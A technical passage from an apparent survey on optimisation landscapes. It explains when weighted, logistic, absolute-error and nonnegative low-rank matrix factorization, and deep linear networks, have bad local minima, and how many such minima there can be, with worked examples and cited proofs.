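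This example depends on the two factors being equal. If they are separate, multiplying u₁ by a number close to one and dividing v₁ by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. But v₁ and v₃ then differ in size, so the two slopes for u₂ no longer cancel. Points with lower loss therefore exist arbitrarily close by, so (1, 0, −1) is not a local minimum.

A slightly larger matrix has a bad minimum even with separate factors:

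| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | missing |
| Row 2 | 1 | missing | −1 | −1 |
| Row 3 | 10 | 10 | missing | missing |
| Row 4 | missing | missing | 10 | 10 |

With one hidden unit, the large entries in row 3 keep v₁ and v₂ almost equal, and those in row 4 do the same for v₃ and v₄. Row 1 then contains the value 1 twice and 1.1 once, and row 2 contains 1 once and −1 twice. This is almost exactly Srebro and Jaakkola's problem with α = 1, because observing an entry twice has the same effect as doubling its weight. Both minima remain, with errors about 0.002 lower than before, so one is still bad even though every observed entry has the same weight.

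Missing entries can also leave the problem without any minimum. Gillis and Glineur give the example of a matrix with rows (1, missing) and (0, 1). No rank-one matrix fits all three observed entries. But U = (1, ε) and V = (1, 1/ε) give a product with rows (1, 1/ε) and (ε, 1), whose error is ε². As ε shrinks, the error approaches zero and the prediction for the missing entry grows without limit. If all entry weights are positive, a best approximation always exists.

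### Logistic loss and cross-entropy

A table of yes-or-no data calls for a different loss. In a low-rank logistic model, an entry x of UVᵀ stands for log-odds, and the predicted probability of a yes is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the true probability is p, the cross-entropy loss is

−p log σ(x) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(x)).

For a single recorded answer, p is 0 or 1, and this is the usual logistic loss.

The second derivative of the loss is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), whatever p is. It equals 0.25 at x = 0, 0.045 at x = 3 and 0.007 at x = 5. The curvature therefore depends on the prediction, whereas under plain squared error it is the same for every entry and every prediction. Srebro and Jaakkola fit logistic models by replacing the loss with a quadratic approximation around the current prediction, taking a step on the resulting weighted approximation problem, and repeating. The entry weights are the curvatures,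 so the most uncertain predictions get the largest weights.

A pair of factors U and V is a second-order point of the logistic loss exactly when it is a second-order point of the weighted problem given by the quadratic approximation at that pair. This is because the Hessian with respect to U and V depends only on the slope and curvature of the loss in each entry, and the approximation matches both.

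Bad local minima can occur even when every entry is observed and counts equally. Suppose the true probabilities are

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Row 2 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

and the network has one hidden unit. The true log-odds are positive in three entries and negative in the fourth. As in the weighted example, a rank-one matrix without zeros must get at least one sign wrong, and it can choose any of the four entries.

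If the lower-left entry has the wrong sign, log-odds of (2.4, 18) in the first row and (−0.32, −2.4) in the second give a loss of 1.26. If the upper-right entry has the wrong sign, log-odds of (2, −0.36) and (11, −2) give 1.40. To get from one solution to the other, the network must again pass through a matrix with a row or column of zeros. There it predicts a probability of one half for two entries, which adds at least 2 log 2, or about 1.39, to the loss. The other two entries add at least 0.11 even when their predictions are perfect, so any path between the two solutions must reach a loss of about 1.50. Since the loss also grows without limit as any log-odds become very large, each choice of wrong entry has its own local minimum. The lowest losses for the four choices are about 1.26, 1.29, 1.29 and 1.40, so three of these minima are bad.

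In this example, the entry with log-odds of 18 has a curvature of about 10⁻⁸, so it is almost the same as a missing entry, while the one with log-odds of −0.32 has a curvature of 0.24. Keeping all predictions moderate prevents such unequal curvatures. Li and colleagues show that if every entry of the product stays within about 1.3 of zero, the largest curvature is at most 1.5 times the smallest. There are then no bad local minima in that region, provided that every entry is observed and the best unrestricted solution has rank at most k. The curvature of cross-entropy with more than two classes also depends on the predicted probabilities.

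### Absolute error

Using absolute instead of squared errors reduces the influence of outliers, but it can create bad local minima even when the hidden layer does not limit the rank. *Nonsmooth rank-one matrix factorization landscape* (2022) considers a network with one input, one hidden unit and two outputs, with targets 0 and 1 and the loss

|x₁y| + |x₂y − 1|.

Here x₁ and x₂ are the outgoing weights and y is the incoming weight. The loss is zero at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = y = 1. But every point with y = 0 and |x₂| < |x₁| is a bad local minimum with a loss of 1. For small y, the loss is |x₁y| + 1 − x₂y, so moving y away from 0 increases the loss through |x₁y| by more than x₂y can reduce it.

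One hidden unit can express every linear map from one input to two outputs, so the rank limit excludes none of these maps. The sharp corner in |x₁y| causes the bad local minimum. If the errors were squared, the first term would grow only as y², and a small y with the same sign as x₂ would reduce the loss whenever x₂ is not zero.

### Finding the best approximation is NP-hard

It might still be possible to find the best weighted approximation by some method other than training. Gillis and Glineur prove that this is NP-hard in general, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for a huge class of problems that have none so far. They prove two results for a single hidden unit:

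- If the entries of A are 0 or 1 and the entry weights lie between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to find a solution whose error is within 2⁻¹¹(mn)⁻⁶ of the minimum.
- If the entries of A lie between 0 and 1 and the entry weights are 0 or 1, so that some entries are missing, it is NP-hard to come within 2⁻¹²(mn)⁻⁷ of the lowest possible error.

Both results extend to any fixed number of hidden units. The first remains true if all entry weights are strictly positive.

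The proof starts from another NP-hard problem, finding the largest block of ones in a matrix A of zeros and ones. A block is a set of rows and a set of columns, not necessarily adjacent, that meet only in ones. The proof assigns an entry weight of 1 to the ones in A and a very large entry weight d to the zeros. A good rank-one approximation must then be close to zero wherever A is zero, so it can fit only a single block of ones. Its error is close to the number of ones outside that block, so the size of the largest block can be worked out from the error of the best approximation.

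In the same construction, local minima approach blocks of ones that cannot be extended by another row or column as d grows. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1) has four such blocks, two with four ones and two with three. Gillis and Glineur plot the error for similar entry weights and find four local minima, one near each block. The larger blocks leave out three of the matrix's ones and the smaller blocks leave out four, so the two minima near the smaller blocks are bad when d is very large.

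The hardness results concern the worst case and extremely unequal entry weights. In the proof of the first result, the largest entry weight is 2¹⁰(mn)⁶ times the smallest, or about 10¹⁵ for a 10×10 matrix. Gillis and Glineur leave open how far this ratio can fall before the problem stops being hard. They also note that their results do not rule out an efficient algorithm whose error is within a constant factor of the minimum. NP-hardness alone does not imply bad local minima, since local search could fail for other reasons.

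### Nonnegative factors

Plain squared error can have bad local minima if the factors are restricted. In clustering and image analysis, the entries of U and V often have to be zero or positive. Zhang (2026), in *Nonnegative Low-rank Matrix Recovery Can Have Spurious Local Minima*, shows that this constraint can create bad minima even when every entry of the matrix is observed and counts equally.

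In the smallest case of Zhang's example, four data points form two clusters. The 4×4 target has a 3×3 block of ones for the first three points, a 1 in the last diagonal entry for the fourth, and zeros elsewhere. Its rank is two, and the model UUᵀ can fit it exactly with two hidden units, one for each cluster. But if both units are used for the large cluster, with the first three rows of U equal to (1/√2, 1/√2) and the last equal to (0, 0), the product reproduces the block of ones exactly but gives 0 instead of 1 for the last diagonal entry, so the squared error is 1.

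To fit the last entry, the fourth row of U must change to some (z₁, z₂). For small values, this reduces the error in the last entry by about 2(z₁² + z₂²), but it also makes the fourth point overlap with the other three, which adds 3(z₁ + z₂)² to the error. If z₁ and z₂ cannot be negative, the increase is always larger, because (z₁ + z₂)² is at least z₁² + z₂². Without the restriction, (z₁, z₂) = (t, −t) would avoid the overlap and reduce the error. Zhang proves that changing the other rows at the same time does not help, and that the same bad minimum exists with separate factors. The minimum remains with more hidden units, as long as there are fewer of them than points in the large cluster.

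If the true matrix has rank one and every entry is observed, Zhang finds no bad local minima when the factors are equal, or when they are separate and a particular penalty keeps them balanced. But this result is fragile, as Zhang shows by constructing indirect measurements of a rank-one matrix. These measurements change the size of every low-rank matrix by an arbitrarily small proportion, but the nonnegative problem still has a bad local minimum.

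## Why a bad local minimum must use every hidden unit

If the loss is smooth and convex, a bad local minimum can occur only where the product UVᵀ has rank exactly k, the number of hidden units. At any lower rank, the network has an unused hidden unit that can be used to reduce the loss. In the weighted and logistic examples, which have one hidden unit, the products at the bad minima do have rank one.

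### Putting an idle unit to work

Write ℓ(P) for the loss as a function of the product P = UVᵀ, and G for its gradient, the m×n matrix of slopes with respect to the entries of P. Under plain squared error, G is −2 times the residual. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to U is GV and the gradient with respect to V is GᵀU, so at a critical point

GV = 0 and GᵀU = 0.

If G is zero, then P minimises ℓ over all m×n matrices because ℓ is convex, so no choice of weights can do better. G is therefore not zero at a bad local minimum.

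Suppose P has rank below k at a critical point where G is not zero. Then U or V must have rank below k, since two factors of rank k would give a product of rank k. Suppose it is U; the other case works the same way with the roles swapped. Then there is a vector w of length one with Uw = 0. Let R be an orthogonal matrix whose last column is w. Replacing U by UR and V by VR is a symmetry that leaves the product unchanged. The last column of UR is Uw = 0, so the last hidden unit now has no outgoing weights and no effect on the output.

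The unit's incoming weights b = Vw may also be zero. If so, let σ be the largest singular value of G, with singular vectors p and q, so that pᵀGq = σ. Setting the unit's outgoing weights to −εp and its incoming weights to εq changes the product by −ε²pqᵀ and the loss by about −σε², so the loss has negative curvature in this direction. Each singular value σᵢ of G gives the Hessian a pair of eigenvalues, σᵢ and −σᵢ. For diag(3, 2, 1) with one hidden unit and all weights zero, G has singular values 6, 4 and 2, which give the eigenvalues −6, −4 and −2 mentioned earlier.

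If b is not zero, giving the unit outgoing weights −εp has a side effect, because it adds −εpbᵀ to the product. But Gb = 0 at a critical point, so this addition does not change the loss to first order. It can raise the loss by at most about Cε², for some constant C. To outweigh that, change the incoming weights from b to b + tεq, where t is a fixed number. The loss then changes by at most about

(C − tσ)ε²,

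which is negative once t exceeds C/σ. The critical point is again a strict saddle. Nouiehed and Razaviyayn (2018), in *Learning Deep Models*, prove this result for a general convex loss: with one hidden layer, every critical point whose product has rank below k is either a global minimum or a strict saddle. So if training stops at a second-order point and the network has an idle unit, it has found a global minimum.

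A bad local minimum cannot have a hidden unit that is only barely in use either. Let s be the smallest of the k nonzero singular values of P, and suppose that the second derivative of ℓ along any change D in the product is at most β‖D‖². We can choose the factors so that one hidden unit contributes the singular component of size s, with incoming and outgoing weight vectors each of length √s. Adding −εp to its outgoing weights and εq to its incoming weights changes the loss by at most about (βs − σ)ε². Small changes cannot lower the loss at a local minimum, so σ ≤ βs.

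For plain squared error, β = 2 and σ is twice the largest singular value that the network omits. The inequality then requires the largest omitted value to be no bigger than the smallest one kept, and this condition makes the solution a global minimum. With unequal entry weights, β is twice the largest entry weight, and the inequality no longer rules out bad minima.

### Pure and spurious critical points

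Trager and colleagues explain the same result through the shape of the set of matrices of rank at most k. The weights determine a product, which determines the loss, and a zero gradient can come from either step. They call a critical point pure if the product is a smooth point of the set of matrices the network can represent and a critical point of ℓ on that set. Otherwise they call it spurious.

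This almost reverses the usual meaning of "spurious", since every bad local minimum in a network with a bottleneck is pure under their definition.

Where P has rank exactly k, the set is a smooth curved surface, and the directions along it are the matrices of the form XVᵀ + UYᵀ. The gradient G is perpendicular to all these matrices exactly when GV = 0 and GᵀU = 0. These are the equations for a critical point in the weights, so a zero gradient in the weights means ℓ has no slope along the surface. Trager and colleagues also show that minima in the weights correspond to minima on the surface, and saddles to saddles.

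The set of matrices of rank at most k has a corner at any P of rank below k. From there, the network can add a small multiple of any rank-one matrix without exceeding rank k. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, so if the gradient G with respect to P is nonzero, the loss must fall along P − tpqᵀ for some p and q, in proportion to t when t is small. In terms of the weights, t is ε², so the gradient is zero but the curvature in that direction is negative.

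Adding a unit can thus turn a pure critical point into a spurious one. When the target is diag(3, 2, 1), the product diag(0, 2, 0) is a pure critical point for a network with one hidden unit. With two units, it lies at a corner of the larger set of matrices of rank at most two. Weights that give this product can still form a critical point, and Trager and colleagues prove that the product at any such point is critical for ℓ among matrices of the same rank. But a network with two units can also change the product in ways that raise its rank.

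They also prove, without using second derivatives, that points of this kind are saddles. The proof changes the incoming weights of the idle unit, whose outgoing weights are all zero, from b to b + δq for a small nonzero δ. The product does not change, because the unit has no effect on the output. But the gradient with respect to the outgoing weights changes from Gb = 0 to δGq, which is not zero. If the original point were a local minimum, the new one would be too for small enough δ, since it has the same loss and lies inside the neighbourhood where no point has a lower loss. A local minimum cannot have a nonzero gradient, so the original point was not a local minimum. This method of proof comes from Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*.

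For a smooth convex loss ℓ, the network therefore has a bad local minimum in the weights if and only if ℓ has one on the set of matrices of rank at most k. Writing the matrix as a product adds saddle points but no bad local minima.

Other ways of parameterising a model can add bad minima. Nouiehed and Razaviyayn give an example with a single weight w, where the model's output is z = w³ − 2w² + w − 1 and the loss is (z − 1)². As a function of z, the loss has one minimum, at z = 1, which the model reaches at w = 2. But z also has a local maximum of −23/27 at w = 1/3. Changing w slightly in either direction lowers z and moves it further from 1, so w = 1/3 is a bad local minimum, with a loss of about 3.43.

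### Networks without a bottleneck

Laurent and von Brecht prove that a network with k ≥ min(m, n), called a filling network, has no bad local minima under any differentiable convex loss. For networks with one hidden layer, the idle-unit argument gives most of the proof.

If k is larger than min(m, n), the product always has rank below k, so the network has an idle unit and no local minimum can be bad. If k equals min(m, n), the only case left is a product of rank k. If there are no more inputs than outputs, then k = n, so V is square with full rank, hence invertible, and GV = 0 gives G = 0. If there are fewer outputs than inputs, U is invertible and GᵀU = 0 gives G = 0. Since ℓ is convex, G = 0 means that the product is a global minimum.

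The theorem covers cross-entropy and weighted approximation, including problems with missing entries, and requires no assumption about the data. It also covers many networks with few hidden units. Laurent and von Brecht point out that a classifier satisfies the condition if each hidden layer has more units than there are classes. A linear network with 32 hidden units that sorts images of digits into ten classes is filling, however many pixels the images have. But a filling network for the example with 10,000 users and 1,000 films would need 1,000 hidden units.

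Trager and colleagues obtain a stronger result for networks with one output. If the product is nonzero, some outgoing weight is nonzero, so GᵀU = 0 implies G = 0. Every critical point with a nonzero product is therefore a global minimum. This includes every critical point with a lower loss than the zero map.

The loss does not have to be convex, as long as every critical point of ℓ is a global minimum. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) proves the result in this form for deep linear networks and adds an efficient test of whether a critical point is a global minimum. Without any such condition, Laurent and von Brecht show that a local minimum of a filling network still has G = 0, but this may not be enough. Their example has one input, one hidden unit and two outputs x and y, with the loss x² − y². If the incoming weight is w and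 the outgoing weights are a and b, the loss is

w²(a² − b²).

At w = 0, a = 1 and b = 0, no nearby weights give a negative loss, so this is a local minimum, although the loss has no lower bound elsewhere. The weights w = 0, a = 0 and b = 1 produce the same zero map but are not a local minimum, since the loss falls to −w² as w moves away from zero. In the proof with the idle unit, the change to the incoming weights must therefore be small, because a large change can move the weights from a local minimum to a saddle even if it keeps the product the same.

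Differentiability is also necessary. In the absolute-error example, the incoming weight is zero at every bad minimum, so the network's only hidden unit is unused. The loss has a corner there and no single gradient G, so the argument does not apply. Laurent and von Brecht use a very similar example, with the convex loss |x| + max(1 − y, 0) − 1, to show that their theorem fails without differentiability.

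Restricting the weights can have the same effect. In the clustering example with nonnegative factors, two hidden units represent the large cluster, so the product has rank one and one of the units is redundant. But using that unit to fit the fourth point requires a negative weight, which isn't allowed.

Laurent and von Brecht say the network must also be filling, because ℓ may have a zero gradient only at matrices whose rank is too high for the network. No local minimum of the network can then have G = 0. Trager and colleagues reply that this does not show that bad local minima exist. Under plain squared error, a network with a bottleneck usually cannot reach a point where G = 0, but it still has no bad local minima.

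When the loss is smooth and convex and the weights are unrestricted, bad local minima therefore occur only if there is a bottleneck, but a bottleneck does not always produce them.

### What a second hidden unit does

By the same argument, a known bad minimum must become a saddle when the network gains a hidden unit whose weights are all zero. The new unit leaves the product of the weight matrices unchanged, so the product's rank is now less than the number of hidden units.

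In Srebro and Jaakkola's example with double weight on the diagonal, the bad minimum has an error of 2.61. Its gradient G has one nonzero singular value, about 3.5. The best way to start using a second unit is to give it outgoing weights ε(0.90, −0.44) and incoming weights ε(0.44, 0.90). This adds ε² times the following matrix to the product:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
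| Row 2 | −0.19 | −0.39 |

The upper-right entry changes most, where the old solution has −0.32 but the target is 1.1. With one hidden unit, correcting this sign meant passing through a matrix with a row or column of zeros, which raised the error to at least 3. With two units, the error falls from the start, by about 3.5ε², and reaches 0.25 when ε² is 1.34. Further training can reduce the error to zero, because two units can represent every 2×2 matrix.

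The 3×3 example with missing entries has equal factors, so a second unit can add only matrices of the form yyᵀ. The argument then works only if yᵀGy is negative for some vector y. At the bad minimum (1, 0, −1), setting y = δ(1, 1, 1) reduces the loss by about (8ε + 2ε²)δ², where ε is the small number in the true matrix. At ε = 0.1 the reduction is about 0.82δ², so the second unit turns this minimum into a saddle too.

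The logistic example behaves the same way. At the bad minimum with a loss of 1.40, the largest singular value of G is about 0.60, so a second unit reduces the loss by about 0.60ε² at first. With two units, the network can reproduce the true probabilities, which gives a loss of 0.27.

But this does not mean that a network with k + 1 units has no bad local minima. The argument removes every bad minimum whose product has rank k or less. There may be new ones that use all k + 1 units. For example, put Srebro and Jaakkola's matrix in the corner of a larger one:

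| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The first two diagonal entries have weight 2 and the rest have weight 1. With one hidden unit, the best solution fits only the 3, with an error of 6.21. If a second unit then fits the 2×2 block, it can reach either of the two solutions from the smaller problem, with a total error of 2.27 or 2.61.

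The solution with an error of 2.61 is still a local minimum. To help correct the 2×2 block, the unit that fits the 3 would have to put nonzero entries x in the third column and y in the third row, where the target is zero. For small x and y, this changes the block by about xyᵀ/3 and reduces its error by at most about 1.2‖x‖‖y‖. But the new entries add ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² to the error, and that sum is at least 2‖x‖‖y‖. The product has rank two, so both units are in use. A third unit would turn this minimum into a saddle as well, and since the network would then be filling, no new bad minima could replace it.

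For larger matrices, there can be many steps between the first bottleneck and a filling network. The number of hidden units required to eliminate the last bad minimum depends on the loss and the data.

### Why only the narrowest layer matters

In a deep linear network, the width r of the narrowest layer limits the rank. Li Zhang (2020), in *Depth creates no more spurious local minima*, proves that for any differentiable convex loss, a deep network has a bad local minimum if and only if the network with a single hidden layer of width r has one for the same loss and data. ("Spurious" has its usual meaning in that title.) For instance, a network with layers of 1,000, 50, 3, 50 and 1,000 units has bad local minima exactly when one with a single hidden layer of three units does.

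Extra layers cannot remove a bad minimum. Suppose the shallow network has a bad minimum with factors A and B, where A holds the weights after the narrow layer and B holds the weights before it. The deep network can represent A as the product of its upper layers and B as the product of its lower layers. Small changes to the layers then cause only small changes to A and B, which do not reduce the loss.

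For the other direction, Zhang cuts the deep network at its narrowest layer, again writing A for the product of the layers above the cut and B for the product of those below. With B held fixed, the upper layers form a network whose input is the narrow layer. No layer in this network is narrower than its input, so it has no bottleneck. By Laurent and von Brecht's theorem, a local minimum of the deep network therefore has the best possible A for its B, and likewise the best possible B for its A. So A and B form a critical point of the shallow network.

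Zhang then shows that if G is not zero, A and B must both have rank r. If A had lower rank, some combination w of the narrow layer's units would have no effect on the output. As in the step with the idle unit, small changes to the lower layers, made one layer at a time, could then send an extra signal along w without changing the overall product. The changed network would still be at a local minimum, but for a suitable signal, A would no longer be the best choice for the new B, which is a contradiction.

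When A and B have full rank, any small change to A can be made by changing only the last layer of the deep network, and any small change to B by changing only the first. So any small change that would reduce the shallow network's loss is also possible in the deep network. A bad local minimum of the deep network therefore gives a bad local minimum of the shallow one.

Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, had already proved the second direction for squared error. They show that small changes to the layers can raise a local minimum's product to the full rank r without changing the loss. Once the product has that rank, further small changes can produce every nearby matrix of rank at most r, so the product is a local minimum among these matrices. Their proof assumes that the input and output matrices each have linearly independent rows. Zhang's theorem, combined with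 an earlier result for one hidden layer, removes both assumptions, so a deep linear network with squared error has no bad local minima for any data.

Depth can still slow training because it adds non-strict saddles. For any smooth convex loss, including squared error, setting all the weights to zero gives a non-strict saddle if there are three or more weight matrices, unless that point is a global minimum.

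Zhang considers several deep linear networks that receive the same input and whose outputs are added. The combined model has bad local minima exactly when a network with one hidden layer does, if the width of that layer is the sum of the separate bottleneck widths. Two networks with three-unit bottlenecks are therefore equivalent in this respect to a network with one hidden layer of six units. If the same two bottlenecks were placed one after the other, the rank would still be limited to three.

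## How many bad local minima there are

A single problem can have exponentially many bad local minima, but researchers built the known examples to have that many. Small problems with a random quadratic loss usually have one or two local minima, and about 70% of these problems have a bad one. How often training stops at a bad minimum depends on how many starting points lead there. Whether bad minima are "abundant", as claimed in 2014, therefore depends on whether one counts the minima in each problem, the problems that have a bad one, or the training runs that stop at one.

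### Random quadratic losses

Trager and colleagues measured how often bad minima occur when one hidden unit approximates a 3×3 matrix. For each of 2,000 problems, they drew a random target A and a random 9×9 matrix φ, both with whole-number entries between −10 and 10. The loss was ‖φ(A − P)‖², where P is the product of the factors and φ acts on the nine errors written as a column. This loss is the sum of the squares of nine weighted sums of the errors. Like the loss in weighted approximation, it is convex in P, but it also mixes errors from different entries.

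| Local minima | Problems | Share | Real critical points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 597 | 30% | 3 to 7 |
| 2 | 1,005 | 50% | 5 to 9 |
| 3 | 365 | 18% | 7 to 11 |
| 4 | 33 | 2% | 9 to 13 |

With random data, two minima almost never have exactly the same loss, so all but one of the minima in each problem are bad. Bad minima occurred in 1,403 problems (70%). Problems had 1.9 minima on average, of which 0.9 were bad.

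These losses differ greatly from plain squared error. For a random 9×9 matrix φ, the largest curvature of the loss is typically about a thousand times the smallest, compared with a ratio of two in Srebro and Jaakkola's 2×2 example with double weight on the diagonal. The 70% figure therefore shows that bad minima are common under strongly distorted quadratic losses, but it is little evidence of how common they are when entry weights are mildly unequal.

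### Why the critical points multiply

Under plain squared error, almost every 3×3 target has exactly three critical products of rank one. With a random φ, the critical-point equations have 39 solutions, including complex ones. Trager and colleagues explain the increase by comparing a circle with an ellipse.

Suppose we want the point (x, y) on the circle x² + y² = 1 that is closest to a given point (a, b). At a critical point of the distance, the line from (a, b) to (x, y) is perpendicular to the curve. For the circle, this condition is

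bx = ay,

which describes a straight line through the centre. It cuts the circle twice, at the nearest point and at the farthest. For the ellipse x² + 4y² = 4, the condition is

3xy + bx − 4ay = 0.

This is a hyperbola, and it generally meets the ellipse in four points, some of which may be complex. The xy terms cancel in the circle's equation, but stretching the circle at all brings them back.

The extra solutions can include a bad minimum. The nearest point of the ellipse to (0, 0.1) is (0, 1), at a distance of 0.9. The point (0, −1) is a bad local minimum because it is 1.1 away and the distance grows in both directions along the ellipse from there. On the circle, (0, −1) is the farthest point from (0, 0.1).

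All four solutions are real if (a, b) lies inside the caustic, a diamond-shaped curve around the centre, and only two are real outside it. *Euclidean Distance Degrees in Macaulay2* (Huang and Rodriguez, 2026) cites an experiment with 100,000 random points in which an ellipse had 3.05 real critical points on average. Slightly more than half of the points therefore had four real critical points, including a bad local minimum.

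Stretching the curve has the same effect as weighting the errors. Halving x turns the ellipse into a circle but gives errors in x four times the weight of errors in y. The set of matrices of rank at most k, with plain squared error, behaves like the circle. The circle's caustic is a single point, and the matrices' caustic is the set of targets with two equal singular values. This set is too small to divide the space of targets into separate regions, so the number of real critical points is the same for almost every target. A distorted loss has a caustic that separates regions, and the number of minima can change when the target crosses it.

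The number of complex critical points for a typical target is called the Euclidean distance degree. Ottaviani, Spaenlehauer and Sturmfels (2013), in *Exact Solutions in Structured Low-Rank Approximation*, calculate it for equal and for random entry weights. For n×n matrices and one hidden unit, the results are:

| n | Equal weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 39 |
| 4 | 4 | 284 |
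| 5 | 5 | 2,205 |

Unequal entry weights can therefore produce the full increase without any mixing of errors. The numbers are the same with n − 1 hidden units, because each critical product of one problem corresponds to a critical product of the other.

The degree is an upper limit on the number of real critical points, and the actual number is usually much lower. Trager and colleagues' 2,000 problems had 5.3 real critical points on average and never more than 13, although the limit was 39. The limit is more informative for a 2×2 matrix with one hidden unit, where it is six. Minima and maxima of the error J*(θ) alternate as the direction θ of V rotates, so there are at most three minima.

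### The most minima in a small problem

In *On Weighted Low-Rank Approximation*, Rey (2013) looked for minima by training from many starting points on a large collection of random weighted problems. No m×n problem had more minima than the smaller of m and n, and Rey conjectured that this always holds. One example, a 4×3 matrix with two hidden units and entry weights between 0.04 and 1, has three minima, with errors of about 6.2, 6.4 and 7.5.

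Ottaviani and colleagues refuted the conjecture with a 3×3 matrix and one hidden unit:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −59 | 11 | 59 |
| Row 2 | 11 | 59 | −59 |
| Row 3 | 59 | −59 | 11 |

Every −59 in the matrix has weight 9, every 11 has weight 6 and every 59 has weight 1. Of the 39 critical points, 19 are real and seven are local minima. Because of the symmetry of the matrix, three of the seven are global minima, with an error of about 43,560. Three more have an error of about 43,630, which is 0.2% higher. The seventh predicts −25.375 for every entry, and its error of about 75,700 is 74% above the global minimum. All four non-global minima count as bad, although settling for one with 0.2% more error would hardly matter in practice.

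Counts like these are hard to extend to larger matrices. The only sure method that Ottaviani and colleagues know, apart from exhaustively subdividing the search space, is to list all the critical points. For a 4×4 matrix with random weights and three hidden units, their fastest exact calculation took about 15 minutes, and another version took more than a day. Training from many starting points takes less computation but can miss minima. Rey found that training reached some minima only when it started very close to them. The number of minima is therefore unknown for random weighted problems of realistic size.

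### Exponentially many bad minima

When entries are missing, the number of bad minima can double each time the matrix grows by two rows and two columns. The construction by Yalcin and colleagues extends the 3×3 missing-entry example to an n×n target zzᵀ. The model is xxᵀ with one hidden unit, and the data are the entries on the diagonal and directly next to it.

The example starts with z = (1, 0, 1, 0, …), so the observed entries are 1 at the odd positions of the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. A vector x fits them exactly if its odd-numbered entries are 1 or −1 and its even-numbered entries are 0. There are ⌈n/2⌉ odd positions (half of n, rounded up), so there are 2^⌈n/2⌉ such vectors. All are global minima, since nothing in the data links the sign of one odd-numbered entry to the sign of another.

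If we change z slightly so that none of its entries is zero, the observed entries next to the diagonal link the signs of neighbouring entries, and only z and −z still fit the data exactly. But the other minima do not disappear. In the original problem, the loss curves upwards in every direction at each minimum, so the Hessian there is invertible. By the implicit function theorem, a small enough change in the data therefore leaves exactly one critical point near each old minimum. The curvature changes continuously, so it stays positive and this point is still a local minimum. Of the 2^⌈n/2⌉ minima, two are global and the other 2^⌈n/2⌉ − 2 are bad.

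For n = 20, this gives 1,022 bad minima. Since x and −x have the same product, they correspond to 511 different wrong matrices.

Other patterns of missing entries give even more bad minima. Suppose a set of s positions has its diagonal entries observed but all entries between different positions in the set missing, and every position outside the set shares an observed entry with one inside it. If the true vector has large entries at the positions in the set and small ones elsewhere, there are at least 2ˢ − 2 bad minima. The largest possible s is n − 1, reached when the observed entries are one row, the matching column and the rest of the diagonal. The bound is then 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2, or 524,286 for n = 20. With k hidden units and a true matrix of rank k, a similar construction gives at least 2ⁿ⁻²ᵏ − 1 bad minima with different products, if k divides n.

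At the other extreme, a bad minimum can exist when only one entry and its mirror image are missing. This requires the true vector to be large at the two positions that the missing entry connects and small at all the others.

More data can also make the problem worse. Suppose that the data contain only row j and column j of zzᵀ, and that no entry of z is zero. The loss is

(xⱼ² − zⱼ²)² + 2 Σ (xᵢxⱼ − zᵢzⱼ)²,

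where the sum runs over all i other than j. If xⱼ is not zero at a critical point, the slopes with respect to the other entries force every xᵢxⱼ to equal zᵢzⱼ, and the slope with respect to xⱼ then forces xⱼ² to equal zⱼ². If xⱼ is zero, the loss has a direction of negative curvature. So there are no bad local minima. Observing the rest of the diagonal adds a term (xᵢ² − zᵢ²)² for every other i, which is large when xᵢ is close to zero. An entry with the wrong sign can then no longer pass through zero to correct itself. If zⱼ is small enough, the problem now has the 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2 bad minima of the previous construction, although the additional data are correct.

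All these constructions use equal factors, and the 3×3 example loses its bad minimum when the factors are separate. With unequal entry weights, the number of bad minima can grow exponentially even when the factors are separate. One example has N copies of Srebro and Jaakkola's 2×2 matrix along the diagonal of a 2N×2N matrix that is zero everywhere else. The two off-diagonal entries of each copy have weight 1, all other entries have weight 2, and there are N hidden units. If each unit fits one copy, it can settle at either minimum of the 2×2 problem, with an error of 2.27 or 2.61.

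As in the earlier example with a 2×2 block and a separate 3, small changes that use the unit fitting one copy to help correct another add more error than they remove, here at least 1.9 times as much. All 2ᴺ combinations of the copies' minima are therefore local minima with different products, and at least 2ᴺ − 1 of them are bad. For example, a 20×20 matrix with ten hidden units has at least 1,023 bad minima. The worst of these has an error of 26.1, only 15% higher than the 22.7 when every copy is at its better minimum.

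### How often training ends in a bad minimum

One bad minimum can attract a large share of training runs. In Srebro and Jaakkola's 2×2 example with double weight on the diagonal, suppose that training reduces the error by changing the direction θ of V in small steps and refitting U each time. The error J*(θ) has maxima at about 15° and 110°. Training therefore reaches the bad minimum at 154° from any start between 110° and 195° (the same direction as 15°), a range that covers 47% of all starting directions. In Srebro and Jaakkola's experiments, however, gradient methods usually avoided bad minima.

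Yalcin and colleagues prove that training can fail almost always. They again use equal factors and a true vector close to (1, 0, 1, 0, …), but now the only missing entries are those that link two different odd positions. Before the small change to the true vector, the slope of the loss with respect to an odd-numbered weight xᵢ is

4xᵢ(xᵢ² − 1 + s),

where s is the sum of the squares of the even-numbered weights. The slope is proportional to xᵢ itself, so with infinitely small steps xᵢ can never change sign. The even-numbered weights shrink to zero, and each odd-numbered weight ends at 1 or −1, depending on its sign at the start. If the starting weights come from a distribution that depends only on their distance from the origin, such as a standard normal distribution, every combination of signs is equally likely. Each of the 2^⌈n/2⌉ minima therefore attracts the same share of runs.

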